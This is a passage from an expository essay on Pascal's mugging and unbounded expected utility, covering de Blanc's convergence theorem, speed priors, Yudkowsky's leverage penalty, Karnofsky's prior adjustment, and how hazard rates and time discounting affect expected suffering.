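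4. A computer can carry out this conversion and then work out the guaranteed minimum for the new hypothesis's prior. Let q(j) be the largest reciprocal of these minimums for the programs from 0 to j. Since q is computable, B(j) is at least q(j) for infinitely many j, by step 2. In each of these cases, a hypothesis with probability p has a utility of size 1/p or more, so its probability times its utility is at least 1 in size.

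The sum cannot converge, because infinitely many of its terms have a size of at least 1. But if utility is bounded, the sum always converges, so a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

The expected utility of every untried input fails to converge even if no mugger makes a threat. More data would not change this, because the hypotheses that cause the problem agree with every observation so far and differ only about what comes next. The problem arises for utilities, which have no upper limit, but not for ordinary prediction. As *Pascal's Muggle* points out, no hypothesis can give a future observation a probability above 1, so the complicated hypotheses add less and less to a forecast.

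### Policies and unlimited suffering

A single input is a poor model of a life or a government. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, De Blanc (2009) extends the result to an agent that keeps acting and receiving perceptions forever. A policy determines the agent's next action after every possible history, and utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of perceptions.

Because a computer can examine only the beginning of an infinite sequence of perceptions, de Blanc calls utility computably unbounded from below if, for any given level, a computer can show from a finite stretch of perceptions that some sequences are worse. A utility function that subtracts one unit for every person-year of suffering the agent observes qualifies, because later events cannot undo the subtraction. For such a function, the expected utility of every policy is either minus infinity or undefined.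 If utility is unbounded in this sense from above, every policy's expected utility is either plus infinity or undefined, and if it is unbounded in both directions, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

Under the complexity penalty, if suffering is unlimited but good outcomes have a ceiling, every policy has an expected utility of minus infinity, even the policy of devoting everything to preventing suffering. A person who accepts the complexity penalty and unlimited suffering therefore can't use expected utility to argue for any particular project.

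Comparing policies by their differences, as Mark Colyvan proposes in the previous section, does not help either. Suppose one policy starts by paying the mugger and another by refusing. De Blanc's construction needs only a few extra instructions to produce environments that inflict the enormous harm on those who pay and spare those who refuse. A few different instructions produce the reverse. The differences then include infinitely many positive and infinitely many negative terms of size 1 or more, so their sum is undefined.

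### De Blanc's ways out

De Blanc lists four assumptions one could give up, and considers a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest choice. The bound guarantees that the sum converges, but when applied to suffering, it means that additional victims beyond some point make almost no difference to how bad an outcome is.

One could also leave some computable environments out of the sum. If the harm in all the remaining ones stays below a single limit, the expected harm is finite. But someone who gives a hypothesis zero probability can never learn that it is true. How serious this drawback is depends on what one expects from a prior. On the mainstream Bayesian view that Sterkenburg describes, every prior expresses assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely, so leaving out some universes is not irrational in itself. Sterkenburg also presents a version of Hilary Putnam's argument that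 no computable method of prediction can learn every computable pattern. Any method that people could use must therefore miss some patterns. But this doesn't justify excluding the universes with the most suffering in particular, and excluding them to make the sum finite would be circular.

The theorem also does not apply to utility functions that no computer could evaluate. De Blanc's example is an agent that values a sequence of perceptions by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is unbounded but, according to de Blanc, has a finite expectation. Whether the expectation is finite depends on the prior. The paper's sample prior gives program number i a weight of 2^(−i), which falls much faster than a weight based on program length. Program number 1,000,000 is only about 20 bits long, so a penalty on length would give it a weight of roughly one in a million, while the sample prior gives it 2^(−1,000,000).

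The example fails with the standard penalty. Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, proves that the sum of K(s) × 2^(−K(s)) over all finite strings s, where K(s) is the complexity of s, is infinite. If the sum were finite, one could divide each term by a constant to make a new prior of the same general type. For complex strings, the new prior would exceed the standard one by a factor that grows without limit, which is impossible because the standard prior is never smaller than any prior of that type by more than a fixed factor. Tadaki's theorem also applies to computable functions that rise much more slowly than K, such as its logarithm rounded down. An uncomputable scale is of little use here anyway, because a computer can count person-years.

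The remaining option is to stop defining utility on perceptions. De Blanc calls that definition perhaps the paper's most questionable assumption. It is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves. The objection is especially relevant to the mugging, since the person who pays the five dollars will never see the 3↑↑↑↑3 victims. But defining utility on something other than perceptions would not be enough to make the sum converge. The calculation with 10^k person-years counted victims who might never be observed, and its total was infinite. De Blanc's argument needs only a computable recipe that produces, for any number, a hypothesis that fits the data and contains at least that much value or disvalue. "A universe like ours, plus N people in agony somewhere else" is such a recipe.

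### Penalties for running time

Another way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to penalise a hypothesis for the computation it requires as well as for its length, as Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior (2002) does. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) defines the weight of an n-bit program that runs for t steps as 2^(−2n)/t, so doubling the running time halves the weight.

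This would make expected suffering finite if every person-year takes at least one step to compute. In that case, a program that simulates N person-years runs for at least N steps, so its weight is at most 2^(−2n)/N. Multiplying by N gives a contribution of at most 2^(−2n), and the contributions of all programs add up to at most 1. De Blanc's theorem does not apply because the prior no longer has a computable minimum. Some short programs run for as long as the busy beaver function allows before they produce anything, and their weights shrink accordingly.

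The running-time penalty works only when large stakes require correspondingly long computations, as simulating real victims presumably would. It fails if an agent's utility is a number that appears on a screen. A program can print a 1 followed by t zeros in about t steps, and it needs to contain little more than the number t. Its weight therefore falls roughly as a power of t, while the printed number is 10^t, so the expected utility still diverges.

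Yudkowsky considered such a penalty in 2007 and asked, "This is a hack that solves the problem, but is it true?" Coarsely simulating one human mind takes exponentially less computation than simulating the quantum physics of a whole universe, so someone who penalises running time might have to conclude that the universe is probably such a coarse simulation. Yudkowsky makes the same point about memory, since a program needs less of it if the galaxies are only small lights on a painted backdrop.

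More astronomical observations might not settle the matter, because a good enough backdrop would produce the same telescope images. Even if a convincing backdrop needs extra instructions about what to draw and when, they lengthen the program by a fixed number of bits, which can't make up for a saving in computing time that grows with the size of the universe. The time penalty thus rules out the mugger's victims for a reason that also counts against the existence of most stars. *Pascal's Muggle* instead adds a penalty tied to the number of people one's choice affects.

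### What newer work on universal agents assumes

The agent de Blanc had in mind is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI predicts its environment with a version of Solomonoff's prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In the usual version, rewards come from a finite set, and the weights on the time steps add up to a finite total. No history can then be worth more than the largest reward times that total, so utility is bounded.

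Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the sum of rewards with a more general utility function but keep a prior of 2^(−K) for each environment, where K is the environment's complexity. They assume that the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step and that utility is never negative. They also assume that utility is continuous, meaning that as a history gets longer, the range of utilities it could still end up with shrinks to a single value.

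Together these assumptions make utility bounded. If it were unbounded, at least one of the finitely many first steps would leave it unbounded, as would at least one of the steps after that, and so on. Following those steps forever gives a history whose range of possible utilities never narrows, which contradicts continuity. The more general agent has well-defined values because its utility is bounded, as de Blanc's theorem would suggest.

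Boundedness alone does not guarantee a best policy. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent can press a button once for a reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the time when it presses. No reward exceeds 1, but waiting one more step is always better, and an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Continuity rules out this case because, however long the agent has waited, its final reward could still be zero or close to 1.

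Unlimited suffering violates these assumptions. Adding a constant to every utility can remove negative values only if there is a worst possible outcome. An undiscounted count of person-years is also not continuous, because after any finite period the future may still contain any amount of suffering. Giving later years less weight makes it continuous only if the weights shrink fast enough and the suffering in any one year is bounded.

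## Lowering the probability of a claim as its stakes rise

The complexity penalty fails to stop the mugger because an enormous number can have a short description. A direct remedy is to lower the probability in proportion to the number of people affected, so that a claim to affect a million people starts out a thousand times less likely than a claim to affect a thousand. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this in 2007 as an answer to Yudkowsky's mugger. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* quotes him as saying he would assume that "states with many people hurt have a low correlation" with what a random person claims to be able to do.

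### The leverage penalty

Hanson's reason is that few people can have great power over others, whatever the world is like. In a population of a million where each person's fate depends on one decision-maker, at most 1,000 people can each decide the fate of 1,000. A person picked at random therefore has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one of them.

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky calls this rule the leverage penalty and allows for shared responsibility. He lets up to ten people jointly decide an event and up to ten such events settle one person's fate, so each fate depends on at most 100 decisions. In a population of N, there are at most 100N links between a decision-maker and a fate. Anyone responsible for X people has X of these links, so there can be at most 100N/X such decision-makers. The chance of being one of them is therefore at most 100/X, however large the population.

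If the prior is 1/X and the stakes are X lives, their product is one life, whatever X is. Evidence then changes the product. Let L be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. By Bayes's rule, the claim's new probability is about L/(L + X), and the expected number of lives is

LX/(L + X)

The expected number of lives at stake is close to X when X is much smaller than L, and close to L when X is much larger. Given evidence that favors the claim by a billion to one, a claim about 1,000 people counts for almost 1,000 lives, while claims about 10^20 people or a googolplex people each count for about a billion. Once X is far above L, a mugger gains almost nothing by naming a larger number and needs better evidence instead.

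The penalty alone narrowly fails to make expected harm finite. If the chance of affecting more than X people is 1/X, the tail exponent is exactly 1, and every class of outcomes adds the same amount to expected harm, as in the St. Petersburg game. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a mugger who offers to save 3↑↑↑3 people for five dollars. If you give the offer a probability of 1 in 3↑↑↑3, it is worth one expected life. You then ask whether the mugger would save a five-hundredth as many people for a penny. The probability is now 500 times higher, so you get one expected life for a five-hundredth of the price.

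Yudkowsky therefore combines the two penalties. A claim about X people that takes n bits to describe gets a prior of about 2^(−n)/X, so it contributes 2^(−n) to the expected number of lives. Such contributions add up to at most 1. As with the penalty on running time, de Blanc's theorem does not apply, because the prior has no computable minimum.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues for a penalty exactly proportional to the stakes rather than a steeper one. Under a steeper penalty, a person might refuse to pay $20 at once but agree to 2,000 payments of a penny, each for a proportionally smaller promise. But a proportional penalty has the same defect, because each penny saves one life in expectation, and so does a single payment of $20. To be consistent, a person has to treat all the offers as a single claim about what the mugger can do.

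### A prior that no evidence can overcome

In *Pascal's Muggle*, a person refuses the mugger, who then tears a hole in the sky and shows them the control panel that would save a googolplex lives. The person still refuses, because overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex would take more evidence than anybody could ever see. Yudkowsky calls such a person a "Pascal's muggle", after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

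Yudkowsky puts the largest likelihood ratio a person could ever receive at 10^(10^26). He assumes a century of sight at a million bits per second, with at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error in each bit. But those assumptions give a much smaller figure, about 10^(4 × 10^16). Both figures are far smaller than a googolplex, which is 10^(10^100).

The story continues at a physics institute, where a colleague has found simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The muggle works out that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people if the equations are true. People now alive could prevent this by destroying themselves, so they would have power over a googolplex lives. The muggle therefore rejects the equations. A rule that rejects good physics because of what the physics would allow seems mistaken, even if the same rule is right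 to dismiss a stranger in an alley.

Hanson's argument offers a partial defence. It limits how many people have great power but allows any number of people to exist. If there are a googolplex people, a vast number of them will hallucinate a torn sky, or a career in physics on an early Earth, by chance alone. Almost everyone who seems to be in a position to save a googolplex others is then mistaken. The physicist could accept the equations and doubt being in that position, but would then have to conclude that the institute and the colleague are probably illusions.

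The same difficulty arises without Hanson's counting. Suppose R is the largest likelihood ratio that any experience could supply. If that experience would bring someone to even odds on a claim, their prior for the claim must be about 1/R. If the claim puts X lives at stake, the expected number at stake is X/R, which grows without limit as X does. So nobody with consistent beliefs can be open to persuasion about claims of every size and also keep the expected stakes small.

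One response is to act on the evidence while barely changing the belief. If the hole in the sky favors the mugger's claim by a billion to one, the probability that the claim is true rises from 1 in 3↑↑↑3 to a billion in 3↑↑↑3, and paying five dollars saves a billion lives in expectation. The person pays while remaining practically certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky finds this state of mind less foolish than the muggle's but still suspicious.

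Yudkowsky would rather conclude that the prior was a mistake. People have limited computing power and often overlook what their own assumptions imply. Someone who gave a claim a probability of 10^(−100) and then sees strong evidence for it should ask how they arrived at that number rather than just move to 10^(−90). The mugger cannot exploit this by asking people to imagine the evidence, because they revise the prior only after actually seeing it. Yudkowsky admits that this approach is logically incoherent and not fully specified. It also gives no protection once the mugger has put on a sufficiently impressive display, since it has no rule for choosing the new prior.

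### Why 10^80 is a manageable number

Even when a claim's stakes are the size of the visible universe, a person can get enough evidence to overcome its low prior probability. Yudkowsky supposes, very roughly, that the galaxies we can reach could support 10^80 centuries of life, whose fate depends on the 10^11 humans who have ever lived. If each fate can depend on ten occasions, the prior probability of being one of those humans is about 10^11 × 10/10^80, or 10^(−68). Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence, since 2^226 is about 10^68, and the eyes send the brain about a million bits per second.

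The strength of an observation as evidence depends less on how many bits it contains than on what they rule out. A long look at a wall is strong evidence of living on early Earth only if few others ever have the same experience. Yudkowsky thinks such experiences are rare if we take the world at face value, since early humans live only 10^11 of the 10^80 centuries of life. If later civilisations ran 10^20 simulations of each such experience, the stakes would shrink too, because each human's equal share of the future would fall from 10^69 centuries of life to 10^49, which is still very large.

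*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that a prior of 1/X would make humanity's chance of doing anything about global warming one in hundreds of billions, since that many future people might feel the effects. Here too, the prior is only a starting point that evidence can overcome. Overcoming a prior of one in a hundred billion takes 37 bits of evidence, and climate science has supplied far more.

Yudkowsky extends the reply to individual projects. If 10,000 people in history make a major contribution to a project that saves the galaxies, being one of them is only 10^7 times rarer than being an early human, which requires about 23 more bits of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks the experience of donating to such a project can easily supply them. But that experience shows only that someone has donated. Neither it nor the view from the window is evidence about whether the project will save anything.

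The counting argument also fails if the population is infinite, as *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* points out. If people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, person 1 could decide the fate of the first thousand, person 2 the fate of the next thousand, and so on for ever. Everyone would then be solely responsible for a thousand people, although each person's fate would depend on only one decision. Yudkowsky restricts the argument to finite networks of causes and suspects that infinity is at fault. Cosmologists take infinite universes seriously, however, so this restriction is a real limitation.

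### Many victims or long suffering

Hanson's argument concerns the number of people affected. Neither Hanson's remark nor *Pascal's Muggle* applies it to the length of a single victim's suffering, so what follows is an extension of the argument.

Suppose a threat involves N victims who each suffer for T years. The total is N × T person-years, but the chance of being the one who decides falls only in proportion to N. The penalty cancels N and leaves T. Three threats with the same total severity then come out very differently:

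| Victims | Years each | Total person-years | Person-years after dividing by the number of victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1 | 10^20 | 1 |
| 10^10 | 10^10 | 10^20 | 10^10 |
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^20 | 10^20 |

People commonly make choices that affect only one other person, or only themselves. A mugger who understood the penalty would therefore threaten one victim with a very long period of pain rather than threaten a crowd. Threatening more intense pain would work just as well, because it too can be done to a single victim.

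Counting moments instead of people could repair the penalty. Yudkowsky notes that one can leave people out and count the points in a causal network, of which at most 100 in X can have such influence over X others. A longer life contains more points, so the penalty would grow with duration. The figure of 10^80 already counts centuries of life, not individuals.

But the repair also requires assuming that people should treat the present as a random moment from all the moments there will ever be. Oddly, the parents of a baby on its first day would then have to count its age as evidence against a life of 30,000 days, because only one day of such a life is the first. Mortality tables are a better guide. No such tables exist for a kind of suffering that has never happened, so whether the penalty affects long suffering at all depends on whether we treat ourselves as random people or the present as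 a random moment.

Even in its repaired form, the leverage penalty lowers only the probability that one chooser controls whether the suffering occurs, not the probability that it occurs. If eight billion people jointly bring about a future with eight billion victims, there is on average one victim for each chooser, so there is almost nothing to penalise. The penalty can therefore be used against the claim that one person alone can prevent the suffering, but not against the claim that we are heading for it.

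### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reached a similar conclusion by treating the claimed stakes as a measurement with error. GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) begins with the example of restaurant ratings, where most people would trust an average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviews more than an average of 5 stars from three.

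The website BeerAdvocate deals with this by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. The imaginary reviews act as a prior that only many real reviews can outweigh.

For the value of an action, Karnofsky assumes that both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Let the prior have a mean of 0 and a variance of v, and let the estimate be X, with an error whose standard deviation is e. The best combined estimate weights each figure by the inverse of its variance:

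(0/v + X/e^2)/(1/v + 1/e^2) = Xv/(v + e^2)

A mugger's estimate has almost no basis, so the true value could easily be 0 or 2X. Karnofsky therefore makes the error as large as the claim itself. Setting e = X gives

Xv/(v + X^2)

If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error in each claim is as large as the claim itself, a claim of 1 is adjusted to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. The adjusted value is highest when the claim equals the prior's standard deviation, and it falls as claims grow beyond that. With so much error, a true value near zero would produce a large estimate almost as readily as a true value near the claim, so the estimate gives hardly any reason to move away from the prior.

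Karnofsky contrasts this with a common form of caution, assuming a 99.99 per cent chance that the estimate is worthless and multiplying it by 0.0001. The two methods agree when X is about 100. When X is a million, the multiplication gives 100, while the formula gives one millionth.

### How much the bell curve matters

The adjusted value falls partly because a normal prior has a very thin tail. The table keeps Karnofsky's error term but replaces the prior with power laws symmetric about zero, starting at 1 for good outcomes and −1 for bad ones.

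| Prior | Adjusted value of a claim of 10^10 | Adjusted value of a claim of 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, v = 1 | 10^(−10) | 10^(−20) |
| Power law, a = 1.5 | 3.5 × 10^(−5) | 3.5 × 10^(−10) |
| Power law, a = 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Power law, a = 0.9 | 13 | 129 |

For exponents a between 1 and 2, the adjusted value changes in proportion to X^(1−a), so it falls more slowly than under a bell curve. At a = 1 it stays constant as the claim grows, and below 1 it rises. An exponent of 1 is also the border between a finite and an infinite sum for expected harm, so the adjustment can't help anyone who already believes in a tail heavy enough to make expected harm infinite.

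In a comment on GiveWell's post, the philosopher Toby Ord accepted that estimates need adjusting but denied that a normal or log-normal prior is right for the mugging. He did not explain why in that comment. For health programmes, he pointed out that some do harm, which a log-normal prior does not allow, and that others save as much money as they cost, which makes their value per dollar arbitrarily high.

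The result also depends on the error growing with the claim. Suppose instead that the logarithm of an action's value has a standard deviation of one power of ten, and that the error in an estimate has a standard deviation of three powers of ten, however large the claim. The formula then divides the claimed exponent by ten, so a claim of 10^20 has an adjusted median of 100 and a claim of 10^30 has an adjusted median of 1,000. Both claims shrink drastically, but the larger claim still has the larger adjusted value.

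A normal prior can make someone a muggle, whom no obtainable evidence could convince of a large enough claim, at much lower stakes than the leverage penalty does. Believing that an action is worth 100 standard deviations takes about 7,200 bits of evidence under a normal prior, compared with seven under a prior of one in 100. At a billion standard deviations, the normal prior requires about 7 × 10^17 bits, which is more than a person could receive through sight in a century on Yudkowsky's assumptions. Yet historians readily accept that heads of government have made decisions that affected more than a billion people.

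A defender could reply that the prior concerns how much better one action is than another, not how many people an action affects. If ordinary kindness also has a small chance of changing the distant future, the prior's standard deviation is already large, and the great decisions are fewer standard deviations from the mean. This reply is reasonable, but nobody knows how large the standard deviation would be.

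Karnofsky concedes that priors are hard to justify. BeerAdvocate never explained why it adds ten reviews rather than one or 100, and Karnofsky recalls that its rankings changed dramatically when it lowered the number. David Barry, another reader of the GiveWell post, worked out an example involving charities. Suppose a type of health charity appears to save a life for $100, a result in the top 5 per cent. A typical charity of that type needs about $4,500 to save a life if most of them lie within four powers of ten, but about $260 if they lie within one. Karnofsky responds by relying on intuition informed by experience and putting more trust in conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. For a claim of 100 with an error of 100 and v = 1, though, it would take 10,000 independent estimates of 100 to raise the adjusted value to 50.

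### May a prior be dogmatic?

A prior that all but rules out large stakes from the start is often called dogmatic. The obvious objection is that people should work out what is likely before deciding what to do, whereas the dogmatist adjusts the probabilities to avoid a decision they dislike. This is like a doctor concluding that a patient is healthy because an operation would be too expensive.

The best defence builds on Sterkenburg's point that every prior involves assumptions. If someone considers all possible sequences of 100 coin tosses equally likely, then 99 heads in a row reveal nothing about the last toss. To learn anything, a person has to favour some sequences in advance, and most people favour the simple ones. Nobody can justify this preference from experience without assuming it. People hold it because they could not predict or plan without it, and a dogmatist can say the same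 about a prior that keeps expected values finite.

The comparison is only partly convincing. Everyday experience tests a preference for simple patterns, but it rarely tests a refusal to believe in enormous stakes, because that refusal makes almost no difference to everyday predictions. The usefulness of the refusal also depends on what a person values. If someone decides that insects can suffer, a penalty based on moral stakes would require them to lower the probability that a pesticide kills a trillion insects, although nothing about the pesticide has changed.

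Hanson's argument avoids this objection because it counts people and the decisions that affect them, regardless of what anyone cares about. Someone who had never heard of Pascal's mugging could accept it. Karnofsky's prior also has some independent support, since people have experience of how much their actions achieve. But that experience comes from ordinary actions, so it is weak evidence about how fast probability falls as effects become extremely large.

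In response to the objection, Yudkowsky asks what reality would have to be like for the combined penalty to be true. The answer is a collection of universes in which those with longer programs have smaller shares of existence, and each universe divides its share among everything in it. Yudkowsky offers this as a sign that the two penalties are compatible, but admits being confused about what a share of existence might be. Even if the penalties are compatible, that doesn't show that we live in such a reality.

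### Small probabilities with and without support

Scepticism about large claims would do harm if it applied to every small probability. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* lists everyday precautions against very unlikely events. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, yet pilots rehearse for it and people consider this sensible. Astronomers look for asteroids that could destroy civilisation, although the chance of an impact is between one in a million and one in ten million per century. The post concludes that worries about Pascal's mugging are out of place for probabilities of one in a million or above.

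Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher, replied in a comment that much smaller probabilities can also be worth taking seriously. In a close election with N voters, one vote has roughly a 1/N chance of deciding the result, and the result affects about N people. The expected effect stays about the same as N grows, so if voting makes sense in a small country, it makes sense in a huge one. The probability and the stakes cancel as they do under the leverage penalty, but here the 1/N comes from a model of elections. Similarly, if good astronomical data showed that a telescope had a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction, Chappell would multiply that figure by the stakes without hesitation. On this view, a probability is "Pascalian" when someone has more or less made it up and it could be wrong by many powers of ten.

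Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, draws a related distinction between two offers of equal expected value. A shifty man promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. A warlord promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Snow there is very unlikely but consistent with what we believe about the weather, while the magic requires a view of the world that hardly anyone takes seriously. Kaczmarek thinks a rational person may ignore the first offer but not the second.

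An early version of Kaczmarek's rule excluded any outcome that would overturn one's present picture of the world. This caused problems with open questions in physics. Suppose two rival theories of quantum gravity each have a 50 per cent chance of being true, and a home-made device would destroy the world under one and do nothing under the other. Each theory looks absurd to someone who accepts the other, but switching the device on would be reckless. The final version therefore excludes only outcomes that require theories with a tiny combined probability.

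Weak support for a claim is not in itself a reason to give it a low probability. If a probability might equally well be 10^(−9) or 10^(−15), its average is about 5 × 10^(−10), which is 500 times higher than the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. Vagueness about the probability therefore raises the expected value unless something else lowers it. In Karnofsky's formula, a prior centred on zero lowers it, so the argument still depends on having a good prior. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* takes much the same view and recommends lowering the estimate to account for doubt, by powers of ten if necessary, and then acting on the result.

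Many claims about the far future fall between the asteroid and the magic spell. They may need no new physics, so Kaczmarek's rule gives no reason to dismiss them, but nobody has a record of similar events to calculate their probability from. A reader of the same post said people usually multiply five guesses instead, each of which could be wrong by a factor of ten. If all five are wrong by that much in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 100,000.

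## How long a bad outcome lasts, and what time discounting changes

An outcome can be astronomically bad because of its duration alone. Eight billion people in agony for a century come to 8 × 10^11 person-years, and for a billion years, 8 × 10^18. The leverage penalty does little to offset this increase, because the number of victims stays the same. Whether the expected harm is finite then depends on how fast the probability falls as the claimed duration grows.

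### A known hazard rate

The hazard rate of a regime or civilisation is the chance per year that it ends. If the rate is a constant h, the chance of lasting more than t years is e^(−ht) and the mean duration is 1/h years.

With a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year, a regime lasts 100 years on average. Its chance of lasting more than 1,000 years is about 1 in 22,000, and its chance of lasting more than 10,000 years is about 4 × 10^(−44). Every extra 230 years makes survival ten times less likely, but the regime would have to last ten times as long to do ten times the harm. Probability therefore falls much faster than severity grows, and the expected harm is finite. It is larger at lower hazard rates but still finite, even at one in a million a year, when the regime lasts a million years on average.

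### An unknown hazard rate

Nobody knows the hazard rate of a kind of regime that has never existed. Suppose someone thinks it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and h. The chance of lasting beyond t years is then the average of e^(−xt) over every rate x in that range, which is

(1 − e^(−ht))/(ht)

For large t this is close to 1/(ht), so a duration ten times as long is only ten times less likely. That is a power law with a tail exponent of 1, and the mean duration is infinite.

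The result is surprising because the average rate in the range is h/2, which suggests a mean of 2/h, or 200 years if h is 1 per cent. But the mean duration is the average of 1/x, which is very large when the rate x is very low. Rates between 0.1 and 1 per cent have a 90 per cent probability and add about 230 years to the mean. Rates between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent are a tenth as likely, but the regime lasts ten times as long, so they add another 230 years. Each lower band adds the same amount, and there are infinitely many bands approaching zero, so the mean is infinite.

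The table compares three beliefs about a hazard rate of at most 1 per cent. In the last column, the probability density is zero at a rate of zero and rises linearly with the rate.

| | Rate known to be 1% | Any rate from 0 to 1% equally likely | Density rising from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing 100 years | 37% | 63% | 53% |
| Chance of passing 1,000 years | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 |
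| Chance of passing 10,000 years | 4 × 10^(−44) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Chance of passing a million years | 10^(−4343) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| Mean duration | 100 years | infinite | 200 years |

Under both uncertain beliefs, the rate is probably between 0.1 and 1 per cent. They differ in the probability that the rate is below one in a million, which is 1 in 10,000 under one belief and 1 in 100 million under the other. Human history is too short to show which belief is right.

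Lindy's law, a rule of thumb about things that do not age, leads to a similar tail. Under this rule, the longer a technology or an institution has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which concerns how long signals from alien technology might persist, shows that if the expected remaining lifetime is always a fixed multiple m of the present age, durations follow a power law with tail exponent 1 + 1/m. If something that has lasted a century can expect one more century, m is 1 and the exponent is 2. If it can expect ten more centuries, the exponent is 1.1. Both exponents give a finite mean, but only because the rule assumes that the expected remaining lifetime is finite.

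### Permanence and physical limits

The infinite mean also requires the unknown hazard rate to stay the same for ever. Suppose instead that conditions change so much each century that the rate is drawn afresh from between 0 and 1 per cent. The regime then has a 63 per cent chance of surviving any given century, and its mean duration is about 217 years. A few centuries with almost no hazard do not make later ones safer. Anyone who argues that suffering could last for billions of years therefore needs a reason to think that a very stable regime could make its stability permanent.

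Physical limits make the mean finite, though not always small. The last stars should burn out in about 10^14 years. If no regime can outlast them, and every rate from 0 to 1 per cent is equally likely, the mean is only about 2,800 years. A minimum hazard rate has a similar effect. Tarsney (2020), in a draft of *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, gives the example of proton decay, which many physicists expect but nobody has confirmed. If protons have a half-life of 10^30 years, matter disappears at a rate of about 7 × 10^(−31) a year. With that minimum, the mean is about 6,500 years.

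These means are modest because a belief spread evenly between 0 and 1 per cent gives very little probability to very low rates. If someone instead considers each power of ten equally likely, so that a rate between 10^(−14) and 10^(−13) is as probable as one between 0.1 and 1 per cent, the mean is about 3.6 trillion years. An infinite expected duration can therefore shrink to a few thousand years once there is a physical limit, and a finite one can be astronomical. Anyone who defends the astronomical figure has to explain why the very low rates deserve so much probability.

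### Adding a discount for lateness

Discounting at a constant rate d gives a harm t years away a weight of e^(−dt). The Economist's *Deep discount* (1999) calls it troubling that ordinary discounting makes vast gains in the distant future look almost worthless. The choice of rate matters even over a few centuries. The US government's estimate of the harm done by a ton of carbon dioxide was at most $7 in Donald Trump's first term and $190 under Joe Biden, and an article from the Cato Institute attributes much of the volatility in these estimates to different discount rates.

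The rates that economists take from financial markets are too high for suffering. Weitzman (2011), in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, uses a formula named after the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, in which the rate for goods is

ρ + ηg

Here ρ is pure time preference, the discount applied to something only because it happens later. Consumption grows at rate g, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If consumption grows 2 per cent a year and η is 2, the discount rate for goods is 4 per cent even when ρ is zero. But agony is just as bad for a victim in a rich society as in a poor one, so only ρ applies to it.

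Weitzman shows how much this matters using the example of 4°C of warming in 150 years, again assuming 2 per cent growth and no pure time preference. If the warming acts like a loss of income, people today should give up 0.4 per cent of their consumption to prevent it. If it harms things that money cannot easily replace, such as health and biodiversity, they should give up 7.5 per cent.

For a regime with a known hazard rate x, the expected discounted duration is 1/(x + d). Averaging over all rates from 0 to h gives

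ln((h + d)/d)/h

With h = 1 per cent and d = 0.1 per cent, this is about 240 years, where before it was infinite. It grows slowly as d falls, reaching about 460 years at a discount rate of 0.01 per cent and about 920 at one in a million. So if the number of victims stays constant, even someone who thinks pure time preference should be almost zero gets a modest total.

### Growth and gambles that discounting cannot tame

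If the suffering grows by a constant percentage each year, the discounted total is finite only when the hazard rate and the discount rate add up to more than the growth rate. Suppose the number of victims grows by 0.2 per cent a year, doubling about every 350 years, and the discount rate d is 0.1 per cent. The total is then infinite for every hazard rate up to 0.1 per cent. In the example, the hazard rate has a one in ten chance of being that low, so the expected total is infinite too.

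A civilisation that spreads through space at a steady speed cannot keep up such growth, because the volume it occupies rises only with the cube of time. Any positive discount rate eventually outweighs cubic growth, but the total becomes very sensitive to the rate. Lowering d from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent adds about 220 years to the total if the number of victims is constant, but multiplies the total by about 1,000 if the number grows with the cube of time.

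If someone gives even a small probability to endless growth faster than the discount rate d, the expected value is still infinite. Wilkinson accepts that such growth may be physically impossible but thinks we probably do not know that it is. If such growth could produce either happiness or misery, the expected value is undefined, even with discounting.

Discounting also doesn't help with a gamble whose possible outcomes all fall on the same date, because it limits the effect of a long future, not how much can happen at one time. If someone played the Pasadena game in the year 3000, with lives at stake instead of dollars, discounting would multiply every term of the sum by the same factor, and the total would still depend on the order in which the terms were added.

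### Uncertainty about the discount rate

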